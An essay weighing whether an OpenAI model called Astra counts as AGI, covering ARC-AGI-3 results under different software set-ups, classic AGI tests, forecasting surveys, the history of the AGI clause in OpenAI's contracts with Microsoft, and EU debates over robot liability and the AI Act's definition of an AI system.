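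AI models have improved very quickly on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached 7.8 percent.

Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two sets of supporting software. In the standard set-up, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes, and it scored 62.7 percent. The other set-up uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations. Astra scored 99.9 percent with these features, and the run cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 in the standard set-up. In a version of the OpenAI set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

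ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model did. In the standard set-up, scores ranged from 17.5 percent to 62.7 percent, and the run with the most reasoning scored highest. With OpenAI's features, every run scored at least 96.7 percent, including one with the reasoning setting at "none". Extra reasoning made little difference once the software kept track of what had happened, so the lower scores seem to come mostly from Astra losing track of earlier events.

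Wu treats 62.7 percent as closer to the ability of the model alone and 99.9 percent as the ability of a complete system. That is roughly right, although a model that keeps notes isn't working entirely alone. Which score matters depends on the comparison. It makes sense to give Astra and Claude the same software when ranking them against each other. The higher score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, because the human players could remember their previous moves. A person whose only memory between turns was a page of notes would probably do badly too. Still, ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard set-up.

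Burnell and colleagues prefer to test models together with their tools, which favors the 99.9 percent figure, since a customer buys the whole system. But there must be a limit to what counts as part of the system. In a third set-up, Astra could also write and run programs. It built a maze solver for one game, then added code for fighting guards and predicting their patrols. The human players had no such tools, so ARC Prize describes the result as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

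Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, published in October, reports warnings from independent researchers and benchmark makers that Astra's records rely on heavy prompt optimization. OpenAI says the two settings it changed for ARC-AGI-3 were not aimed at that test. The standard result is somewhat reassuring, because ARC Prize controls the set-up and Astra still scored about twice the 30.2 percent that OpenAI lists for Claude Opus 5.

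Even a perfect score would not have settled whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize said when it launched the games that mastering them would not be proof of AGI, and it does not claim that Astra has reached it. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Huxiu adds that Astra invents an efficient private notation for a game and then discards it, so it doesn't build up skill from one game to the next as a person might.

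Later models have strengthened the academic evidence more than the practical evidence. In November, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 on Humanity's Last Exam, 17 points above GPT-6.2 Astra, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Astra, a successor to the model that Brockman and Huang praised, ran five online businesses in December without selling anything.

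### How AI does on older tests

Researchers had proposed tests of general intelligence long before Astra. The AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, checked Astra's results against a long list of these tests and found that Astra had never been given many of them. The verdicts below also cover other AI systems, up to December 2026.

| Test | What a machine has to do | Verdict |
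|---|---|---|
| Imitation game (Turing, 1950) | Pass for a person in a typed conversation | Passed in a short version, by an earlier model |
| Coffee test (attributed to Steve Wozniak) | Make coffee in a stranger's home | Untried by Astra, which has no body |
| Employment test (Nilsson, 2005) | Do the jobs that people are paid to do | Partial, and nobody has measured how much |
| Ten tasks (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) | Complete at least eight | Not passed |

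Turing predicted that by about 2000 a computer would play his game well enough that an average judge would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying it after five minutes. GPT-4.5 fooled its judges far more than 30 percent of the time, so AI has easily met his standard. An expert with several hours to look for weaknesses would be much harder to fool. The AGI Society lists only "prior GPT evidence" for the Turing test because the published experiments used Astra's predecessors. It lists the same for the Lovelace Test.

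To pass the coffee test, a machine has to make coffee in a home it has never seen, which includes finding the kitchen, the coffee and a mug. Physical skill was also part of Marvin Minsky's prediction in 1970, quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. Anyone who thinks that general intelligence includes ordinary physical skill can reject Huang's claim without looking at any scores. But Morris and colleagues count only non-physical tasks, and a paralyzed person can be generally intelligent without being able to make coffee. The test is therefore a questionable measure of general intelligence, though it is a good test for household robots.

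Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted to measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. His test has no pass mark, and nobody has worked out the fraction for Astra. AutomationBench scores are not a substitute because they cover separate tasks, while a job also involves noticing what needs doing, as Luna's trouble with the attendance policy showed.

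Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up their ten tasks for a bet at the end of 2024. Brundage staked $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000 that AI would manage at least eight by the end of 2027. In outline, an AI must be able to:

1. follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarize it accurately
2. do much the same for a new novel
3. write engaging short biographies without inventing facts
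4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
7. write Pulitzer-caliber books
8. write Oscar-caliber screenplays
9. make Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries
10. turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check.

For the books, screenplays and discoveries, the AI must have little or no human help. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a discussion on Physics Forums, quotes Marcus as saying in early September that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. AI now looks close to succeeding at some of them. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence for the video-game task, though that task covers "almost any" game, and simple turn-based games are only a small part of that range. Astra also translated a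 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, into a form a computer could check. But a more capable OpenAI model had found the proof, and the AGI Society rightly warns against crediting one system with another's work.

Roytburg presents the list as a way of making "a well-educated adult" concrete, but hardly any well-educated adults could pass. Seven of the tasks are within reach of capable people with the right training. The other three require work good enough for a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize. Passing requires eight, so an AI that did the first seven would still need to produce prize-level work. The list is a fair basis for a bet because both men agreed to it, but failing it doesn't show that a machine falls short of an ordinary human.

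### The case for "yes"

In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the research and advisory company Forrester accuses critics of moving the goalposts. Marcus helped write the 2025 definition, which used an educated adult as the standard, but he answered Huang with the ten tasks, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

The strongest argument for this claim starts from Agüera y Arcas's view that language models were already general in 2023 and lacked only skill. Astra has much more skill. It is better at mathematics than nearly everyone, and it can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a typical person. It can also use a computer through the screen, so it is no longer limited to programs that engineers have connected to it. Brockman calls this ability "almost this universal connector". *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini,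 2026) reports that he considers computer use a possible start of the AGI era.

Astra fails at many things, but so does every person. Nobody concludes that an accountant lacks general intelligence because she can't write a legal brief. Morris and colleagues' "competent" level, which compares machines with skilled adults, also allows a machine to fail at a minority of tasks.

Brockman also responds to the complaint that Astra's memory is only a set of notes. He thinks it is a detail whether memories are stored inside the model or written on a scratchpad, as long as the system learns from its user and adapts. He finds that scratchpads have worked almost unreasonably well.

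Nobody has compared Astra with skilled adults on a representative set of tasks, which is the measurement that would decide whether Astra is AGI. A collection of tests that interest AI companies is likely to include too much mathematics and programming and too little of the work most people do.

### The case for "no"

Most critics accept that Astra is impressive but object that "general" implies a certain consistency, and that a few ordinary failures can matter more than many brilliant successes. Toby Walsh said in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also requires consistency, according to Bauschard's *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* (2026). By his standard, a system that performs like a Nobel laureate in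 one setting and is helpless in another would not count as AGI.

OpenAI's charter sets another demanding standard, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that earns less than half the marks on office procedures is unlikely to meet it. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that he had asked the previous model, GPT-5.6, to move his old iTunes playlists to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to "babysit" it for three hours.

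Halperin also thinks that interest rates should rise if investors expect AGI to transform the economy, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and companies that expect fast growth want to borrow more. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about a point to real (after-inflation) interest rates. Rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centers, but Astra added little. He cites research by Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major AI releases.

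This is better evidence about growth than about intelligence. A machine could match an educated adult and still take years to affect the economy, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give. Investors may also be wrong. Share prices are even harder to interpret. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia fell 2 percent and CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose 15 percent. Halperin points out that AGI could lower Nvidia's share price, because higher interest rates make future profits worth less today.

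Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, makes a different objection in Information Age. She doesn't believe that Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition or measurement is stable enough to support that judgment. A benchmark score shows only how well a model did on that benchmark. Her objection is effective against Huang, but it is a reason to withhold judgment, since without a way to measure AGI nobody can establish that Astra lacks it either.

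Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, thinks the largest gap is invention, meaning new concepts and research programs rather than success at goals someone else has set. Bauschard reports that ARC-AGI-4 will focus on invention. The Riemann proof narrowed the gap after Knoop said this, though people chose the problem and one of them guided the work.

The results suggest that Astra qualifies under definitions that require broad ability and allow large weaknesses, such as Agüera y Arcas's. It does not yet qualify under definitions that require dependable, independent work, including OpenAI's own. It is still unknown whether Astra reaches the "competent" level in between, but a large comparison with skilled adults could answer that.

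### Why people disagree more as AGI gets closer

Huxiu argues that the dispute is evidence that AGI has not arrived, because people would stop arguing once a machine had crossed the threshold. It notes that even OpenAI's leaders gave three different accounts of the company's progress: AGI would come by the end of the year, it was 80 percent complete, and it had become a spiritual concept.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute, has argued that disagreement over a definition grows as the target gets close. A driver 500 miles from Chicago doesn't need to know whether "Chicago" means the airport, the city limits or a particular street downtown, because the route is the same. Thirty miles away, the driver has to choose. Similarly, when researchers talked about AGI in 2006, one might have had conversation in mind, another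 office work and a third scientific discovery. They could all say it was decades away and appear to agree. Now that machines can hold a conversation, do some office work and do a surprising amount of scientific discovery, the same three people would give different answers.

Brockman's experience fits this. He told Stratechery that OpenAI had originally expected a moment that everyone would recognize as AGI, but that "it hasn't played out like that at all". Irving's argument undermines Huxiu's inference, because one would expect heated disagreement shortly before the threshold, at it and for some time afterward. It doesn't show that Astra is AGI, since a system can be close to AGI without having reached it.

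### How wording changes the forecasts

The same problem affects predictions. In January 2024 the research group AI Impacts published a survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The group asked some of them, chosen at random, when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. It asked others when machines would be able to carry out every occupation better and more cheaply, which it called full automation of labor. Their combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2116.

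The 69-year gap is hard to justify. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible, not what companies would do.

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts didn't know the cause, but they offered some possibilities. Wording may largely explain it. The question about full automation came after questions about particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon, and someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may think of obstacles that the phrase "every task" doesn't bring to mind. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People may also not think of an occupation as just a collection of tasks.

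Smaller changes to the question also affected the answers. People gave later dates when asked how likely an event was by a certain year than when asked in which year it would reach a certain likelihood. The forecasts were also unstable. In a survey only a year earlier, the date for AI being able to do every task had been 2060. All of these figures predate reasoning models and the recent results in mathematics, but they remain the clearest evidence that a date for "human-level AI" means little without the exact question.

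Recent forecasts are much earlier, but their definitions still differ. On November 25, 2026, according to Digg, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 percent, with a provisional estimate of 65 percent. He defines it as an AI that can do the kinds of mental tasks that people can typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for an AI that can match the achievements of exceptional people.

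The Free Press Journal reported in October that Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, expects AGI within two to three years. His standard is the full range of human cognitive abilities, including the rarest. He has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Almost no human would pass, so Hassabis's AGI is a much greater achievement than Legg's, yet their dates are only a year or two apart. Either he expects machines to go from typical to exceptional ability very quickly, or the dates are too rough to compare. Khoja's forecast for the 2025 definition falls in the same period but requires a solution to the memory problem.

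The forecasting site Metaculus avoids some of this vagueness by writing detailed conditions. Its question about "weakly general" AI requires a single system to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a reading-comprehension test and the mathematics section of the SAT, and learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its question about "general" AI requires a system to hold a two-hour conversation with expert judges, score highly on tests of knowledge and programming, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. During 2025, the typical forecasts were around 2027 for weakly general AI and the early 2030s for general AI.

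Detailed conditions make a question easier to settle, but they can make the answer depend on something minor. Even if an AI satisfied both Legg and Hassabis, the Metaculus question about general AI would stay open until someone connected the AI to a robot that could build the car.

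## AGI as a term in a contract: OpenAI and Microsoft, 2019 to 2026

For almost seven years, some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. A vague definition of AGI makes forecasts hard to compare, and in a contract it can also affect who receives billions of dollars. The companies changed the test for AGI, who would apply it and what would happen if it was met. In April 2026 they agreed on terms that don't depend on AGI.

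### The charter's definition

The original definition comes from OpenAI's charter of April 2018, which uses the term for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI included no test for AGI and named no one to decide whether a system qualified. It had little need for either then, because no investor's rights depended on the answer. But OpenAI promised to stop competing with another safety-conscious project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI would therefore have had to judge how close a rival was to AGI with no way to measure it, knowing that it might have to stop competing as a result.

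To apply the definition, someone first has to decide how much human direction a "highly autonomous" system may need. An evaluator could count how often a person steps in during a month of work, but the charter sets no maximum. The count also depends on how the developer sets the system up, as it did with Luna. OpenAI could therefore keep a very capable model from meeting the definition by requiring a person to approve its decisions.

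"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans or by what measure. An AI might prepare tax returns for a tenth of an accountant's fee but make twice as many mistakes. It might also outperform the average accountant but not one who uses AI herself. The charter requires machines to do better than people and doesn't exclude physical work, but Fortune (2025) paraphrased OpenAI's definition as a system that does most economically valuable cognitive tasks "as well or better than a human". Under that paraphrase, matching a human is enough, and physical work doesn't count.

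Whether an AI outperforms humans at "most" work depends on how work is measured. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 60 cleaners and carers earn $30,000 each and 40 programmers and lawyers earn $100,000 each. An AI that outperforms only the programmers and lawyers outperforms 40 percent of workers, who earn 69 percent of wages, so it is AGI if "most" refers to wages but not if it refers to workers. Measuring by wages also leaves out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

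"Economically valuable" is also hard to assess because AI changes what work is worth. If software does all the bookkeeping for almost nothing, the price of bookkeeping collapses and people move into other jobs. An evaluator might then find that AI had taken over most valuable work if they used 2018 wages, but that people still did most of it if they used current wages.

A proper measurement would need a representative sample of work, an agreed way to weight it, skilled people to compare with the system, and a record of how much help the system received. OpenAI built part of this in 2025 with GDPval, a test in which experts compare work by AI models with work by people in 44 occupations, without knowing which is which. But the tasks are self-contained assignments, so the test is weak evidence of how a system works when nobody is directing it.

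### 2019: OpenAI's board decides

In July 2019, OpenAI announced that Microsoft was investing $1 billion in it and would become its exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). OpenAI needed money for computing but didn't want to become a product company, so it planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology".

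The contract stayed secret until the spring of 2026, when it became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The charter's definition is the same except that it says "systems", and the difference could matter. If OpenAI had one model that outperformed programmers and another that outperformed warehouse workers, together they might satisfy the charter, but the contract seems to require a single system that can do most of the work. Lawyers could still argue over whether two models behind one interface count as one system.

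OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. VentureBeat quotes OpenAI's explanation that such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Microsoft could keep using the older models but would have no right to the new one. *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* (Ticong, 2025) adds that the contract barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI on its own.

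The arrangement made sense for a nonprofit that wanted to keep AGI out of any one company's control. In its 2018 term sheet for investors, which appears in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), OpenAI put its mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit and warned that money might not matter in the same way in a "post-AGI world". But the AGI clause in the Microsoft contract also gave OpenAI a commercial reason to declare AGI early, since a declaration would free its most valuable technology from Microsoft's license. Microsoft had reason to want a declaration delayed, and to earn what it could before OpenAI's board made one. While OpenAI depended on Microsoft's money and computers, though, threatening a declaration was probably more useful to it than making one.

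Microsoft's executives had few reservations about the clause in 2019, The Information reports, because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. They paid more attention to ordinary business terms. OpenAI had limited investors' profits to protect its mission, but Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, doubted that the limit was very constraining. In an email quoted by GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 court documents, she noted that the cap was "larger than 90% of public companies." She expected Microsoft to make money mainly by selling cloud computing. Major changes to OpenAI's structure needed the approval of investors who had contributed most of the money. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, which gave it a veto that later helped it weaken the AGI clause.

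### 2023: a test worth $100 billion

Microsoft invested another $10 billion in January 2023. The Information later reported that, under that year's agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems with the "ability to generate the maximum total profits" to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). Microsoft was aiming for a similar return, $92 billion, in planning documents from early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

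Accountants can audit a profit, so this test looks much easier to apply than the charter's, but profit depends on prices, competition and costs as well as on what a system can do. Apple made more than $100 billion in its 2025 financial year, mostly by selling phones and services, without building an AGI. A company with an AGI might earn very little if its rivals had one too, or if it gave the system away. The threshold works better as a condition for repaying investors, because it would have stopped OpenAI from cutting off Microsoft before the investors could expect their full return.

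The reported wording also weakens the main advantage of a profit test, because an "ability to generate" profits is a forecast, which an accountant can't check in the same way as money already in the bank. OpenAI would have had an incentive to present optimistic projections, and Microsoft to insist on actual results. Thurrott's *Microsoft, OpenAI Tied AGI Metric to Profits, Not Intelligence* objected that OpenAI had never made a profit and was heading for about $4 billion in revenue in 2024, so the partnership would last "basically forever". Thurrott assumed that the $100 billion was an annual figure, whereas the report describes a total, but OpenAI was a long way from even the total.

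It isn't clear whether the profit test replaced the board's judgment. Ticong describes a declaration by the board and a profit threshold as two separate ways for Microsoft to lose access, and the companies' behavior in 2025 fits that account better. OODAloop, summarizing a press report, says OpenAI's executives believed they were close to being able to declare AGI, while Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it. Fortune reports that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration, which it would have had little reason to fear if OpenAI had first needed to show $100 billion in profits.

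### October 2025: a panel of experts

In 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It needed Microsoft's approval, and a large investment led by the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on the change. GeekWire's account suggests that each side had something to offer the other. On October 28, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that many of Microsoft's rights would continue after one.

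| Right or payment | When it would end under the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's license for models and products | 2032, even for models built after AGI |
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to the technology and to host OpenAI's interface for developers | At AGI |
| Microsoft's access to confidential research methods | When the panel verified AGI, or in 2030 if that came first |
| OpenAI's payments of a share of its revenue | When the panel verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer period |

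Microsoft could now also pursue AGI independently. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, its models had to stay within limits on computing power, which were far above what the leading systems of the day used.

OpenAI still had a strong reason to declare AGI early. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20 percent. GeekWire reports that this revenue exceeded $20 billion in 2025, so at that level each year's delay in declaring AGI would have been worth about $4 billion to Microsoft. The panel made it harder to act on this incentive, but only OpenAI could start the process, by making a declaration.

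An independent panel removes one serious problem, that of a company with billions of dollars at stake judging its own case. It might also be better than a lawsuit. The judge in Musk's trial over OpenAI's charitable mission could tell the jury that "this isn't a technical case", The Information reports, because the question was whether OpenAI had broken its promises. But a court hearing a dispute between Microsoft and OpenAI over a declaration would have had to consider whether the system really was AGI.

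Experts can settle a question reliably only if they share a standard. If Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Gary Marcus had sat on a panel in 2023, they could have agreed on every test result and still disagreed about AGI. The panel would have had to decide whether "most" meant jobs or wages, and whether a model that needed occasional help was "highly autonomous". OpenAI's announcement did not include the experts' names, a selection procedure or a standard of evidence. The companies could therefore have argued about who should sit on the panel, since the choice of experts might largely determine the answer.

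Both chief executives had also played down the term. The Decoder notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. He and his chief scientist preferred to aim for a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and planned to define what that meant when the time came. Leaving the definition until later would be risky if a $4 billion payment depended on it, though it may be a sensible way to run a laboratory.

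### 2026: AGI leaves the contract

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, Microsoft's main rival in cloud computing. In a joint statement the same day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining it "remains the same". This presumably reassured investors that the Amazon deal hadn't changed Microsoft's rights. But the statement didn't include the definition and the 2019 contract was still secret, so outsiders couldn't know whether the current terms used the charter's wording, the profit test or something else.

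The question stopped mattering two months later, when OpenAI (2026) announced a new agreement on April 27. OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its license through 2032 but loses its exclusivity. In return, Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both conclude that the AGI condition is gone.

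The companies didn't announce the size of the cap, but PitchBook's *An Eye on OpenAI* (2026) puts it at $38 billion and projects that OpenAI will reach it around 2028. At a 20 percent revenue share, that corresponds to $190 billion in revenue. Accountants can determine when OpenAI has reached the cap without deciding whether it has built AGI. So when Brockman welcomed the "AGI era" in September, he didn't risk triggering a panel review or a dispute over Microsoft's payments.

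### What fixed dates can and can't replace

The companies found that they could divide the money without a better definition of AGI. The vague clause caused little trouble in 2019, when AGI seemed remote, but it led to conflict once one side thought a declaration was near. A date can also turn out badly for one party. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft will have four more years of access that the original contract would have denied it. But each company could weigh that risk and ask for something in return, and they can bargain again if circumstances change. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026) counts at least three revisions since the start of 2025.

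The 2019 clause was meant to keep AGI out of a commercial partner's hands, and Musk was still worried in 2023 that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". Microsoft's license now covers any model OpenAI builds through 2032, however capable. The fixed date offers no protection against a dangerous system. The clause it replaced was meant to offer some, although it was a doubtful safeguard because the people who would apply it had a financial interest in the answer.

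Legislators may not be able to copy the companies' solution of using a fixed date. OpenAI and Microsoft were mostly protecting their own interests, and either could accept a badly timed date if the other paid enough. A law on dangerous AI is supposed to protect people who took no part in the negotiations, and the danger depends on what a system can do, not on the year. Restrictions that began in 2030 could come two years too late or apply to harmless software. Legislators who want to restrict AGI itself therefore still have to describe the systems they mean, as several American bills try to do.

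## The European Parliament's robot resolution and the AI Act

The European Union now regulates advanced AI without defining AGI, but its legislators began with ideas closer to science fiction. On February 16, 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution on who should pay when a robot causes harm. Its *Civil law rules on robotics* file records 451 votes in favor, 138 against and 20 abstentions. The resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion's living statue, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robots as examples of how long people have fantasized about intelligent machines.

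The resolution had no legal force. It asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to draft a law, because normally only the Commission can propose one. SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), written for technology lawyers, joked that it was hard to tell whether "the 19th or the 21st century has inspired the legislator".

### Asimov's laws

Parliament also referred to Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which he first set out in the 1942 story "Runaround". In outline:

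1. A robot may not injure a human or, by doing nothing, let a human come to harm.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless this would break the first law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this would break the first or second law.

Asimov got many of his plots from the ways these laws fail. In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. They give the order casually, so it has little force, and Speedy's makers have strengthened its third law because the robot was expensive. The pool is dangerous to robots. At a certain distance from it, the order and the danger balance, and Speedy circles the pool. The men will die without the selenium, but Speedy doesn't know that. One of them walks out into the heat so that Speedy can see a human in danger, and the first law overrides the other two.

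Other stories depend on what the words mean. In "Liar!" (1941), a mind-reading robot counts hurt feelings as harm, so it tells everyone what they want to hear. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), a detective works out how someone could commit murder with two obedient robots. One adds poison to a drink without knowing that anyone will drink it, and the other serves the drink without knowing what is in it. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), robots on the planet Solaria attack visitors because their makers have defined a human as someone with a Solarian accent.

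Parliament concluded that Asimov's laws must apply to the people who design, produce and operate robots, because nobody could convert the laws into machine code. That was reasonable in 2017, but a developer can now give a language model the three laws in plain English, and the model will probably apply them reasonably well in easy cases. Harder cases would still depend on what counts as harm, for example whether telling someone an unwelcome truth does.

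### Smart robots and "electronic persons"

Parliament asked the Commission for a common definition of a smart robot that took account of five characteristics:

- autonomy, which it gains through sensors or by exchanging data with its surroundings
- learning from experience and interaction, which is optional
- at least a minor physical form
- adapting its behavior to its surroundings
- not being alive in the biological sense.

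None of these criteria sets a level of intelligence. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a living room would probably qualify, but a language model might not, because its only physical form is the computers it runs on. The last criterion might exclude the robots of *R.U.R.*, which have something like flesh.

Parliament chose these criteria with accidents in mind. Under existing law, an injured person could usually win compensation if they traced the harm to someone who should have foreseen and avoided it. But a robot that learns from its own experience may do something that nobody foresaw. An EU directive from 1985 made manufacturers liable for defective products even if they hadn't been careless, but the injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. If a delivery robot learned a dangerous shortcut a year after leaving the factory, its owner might not have known,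 and its manufacturer could argue that the robot had no defect when it was sold.

Parliament asked the Commission to consider several remedies. Owners or manufacturers might have to buy insurance, as drivers do. A fund might pay for uninsured accidents, and people who contributed to a fund might get limited liability. A public register could link each robot to its fund. The last option was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons" in "the long run", which would make them responsible for making good any damage they caused. Parliament stated that, for the time being, responsibility had to lie with a human.

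The proposal was therefore more modest than the name "electronic personhood" suggests. Parliament was mainly concerned with who would pay for damage caused by robots. It did not attach to that status a right to refuse being taken apart, which was the issue in Data's hearing.

### The experts' letter

Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in France, feared that the Commission would adopt the idea in the AI strategy it was drafting. In a call for signatures published by SIDO Lyon (2018), she wrote that she wanted to fight "this drift". More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics signed her open letter to the Commission, which RENFORCE Blog (2018) dates to March 2018. UP' Magazine puts the total at 220.

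The letter's signatories claimed that Parliament's picture of robots was "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements" (Euronews, 2018). They also accused Parliament of having only "a superficial understanding" of how unpredictable robots are and how they learn, according to the Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*.

The signatories argued that if the law treated a robot like a human being, the robot might acquire rights to dignity or pay, which they thought would conflict with human rights. If the law treated it like a company, people would have to represent and direct it, so its separate status would serve little purpose. They also objected to moving responsibility away from manufacturers.

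Mady Delvaux, the Luxembourg politician who drafted the resolution, had compared electronic personhood to the legal status of a company and said it was not for the near future. After the letter appeared, she said she wasn't sure it was a good idea. But she said the Commission should examine every option because existing law could not cope with machines that learn.

Critics fairly criticized the resolution's opening for drawing on science fiction, but that criticism doesn't refute its argument about liability. The delivery robot can cause an accident that nobody foresaw without being conscious or resembling Frankenstein's monster. The critics had a better case against making the robot an electronic person. An electronic person without money can't compensate anyone, so the scheme would need a fund or insurance, and a fund can pay an injured person whether or not the robot is a legal person.

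In March 2018 the European Commission (2018) invited applications for two expert groups, one on AI and one on liability. Its AI strategy, published that April, did not propose electronic persons. The liability group concluded in November 2019 that autonomous systems didn't need legal personality, because the harm they caused could be attributed to existing people or organizations. Parliament also rejected the idea in October 2020. The EU reached much the same position as Idaho and Utah without passing a ban.

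The EU later dealt with part of the liability problem by changing ordinary product law. Under a directive adopted in 2024, software is a product, manufacturers can be liable for what it learns after sale, and courts can sometimes presume a defect when the technology makes one too hard to prove. The rules apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026.

### What counts as an AI system

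The AI Act, proposed by the Commission in 2021 and in force since August 2024, instead sets rules that companies must follow before anyone is hurt. Its basic category is the "AI system", a machine-based system that can operate with "varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after release. The system must also infer from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions, text or decisions, that can influence its physical or virtual surroundings. It doesn't need a body or the ability to learn once in use.

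The phrase "varying levels of autonomy" could describe Luna, but it also covers systems with very little autonomy. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain that a system is autonomous enough if a person types in all the information and the system then produces an output that nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly. Only systems that people operate entirely by hand fail this condition, so a system that sits idle until someone asks it a question can meet it.

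The inference requirement excludes much more software. A system can infer because it learned from data or because it reasons from knowledge that experts encoded, as early medical diagnosis programs did. The definition excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people. The Commission describes four kinds of excluded software.

| Excluded kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Basic data processing | A database search for everyone who bought a certain product last month |
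| Classical heuristics (rules of thumb) | A chess program that looks ahead and scores positions without learning from data |
| Simple prediction | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average |
| Help with mathematical optimization | A model that speeds up an established weather simulation |

The exclusions are hard to reconcile with the definition. The Commission excludes some uses of linear and logistic regression, which fit a formula to data, even though it accepts that these methods can infer. It treats many years of established use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing, which suggests that a technique could stop counting as AI after it has been used for long enough. It also lists search among the techniques that make software AI, but excludes a chess program that works by searching.

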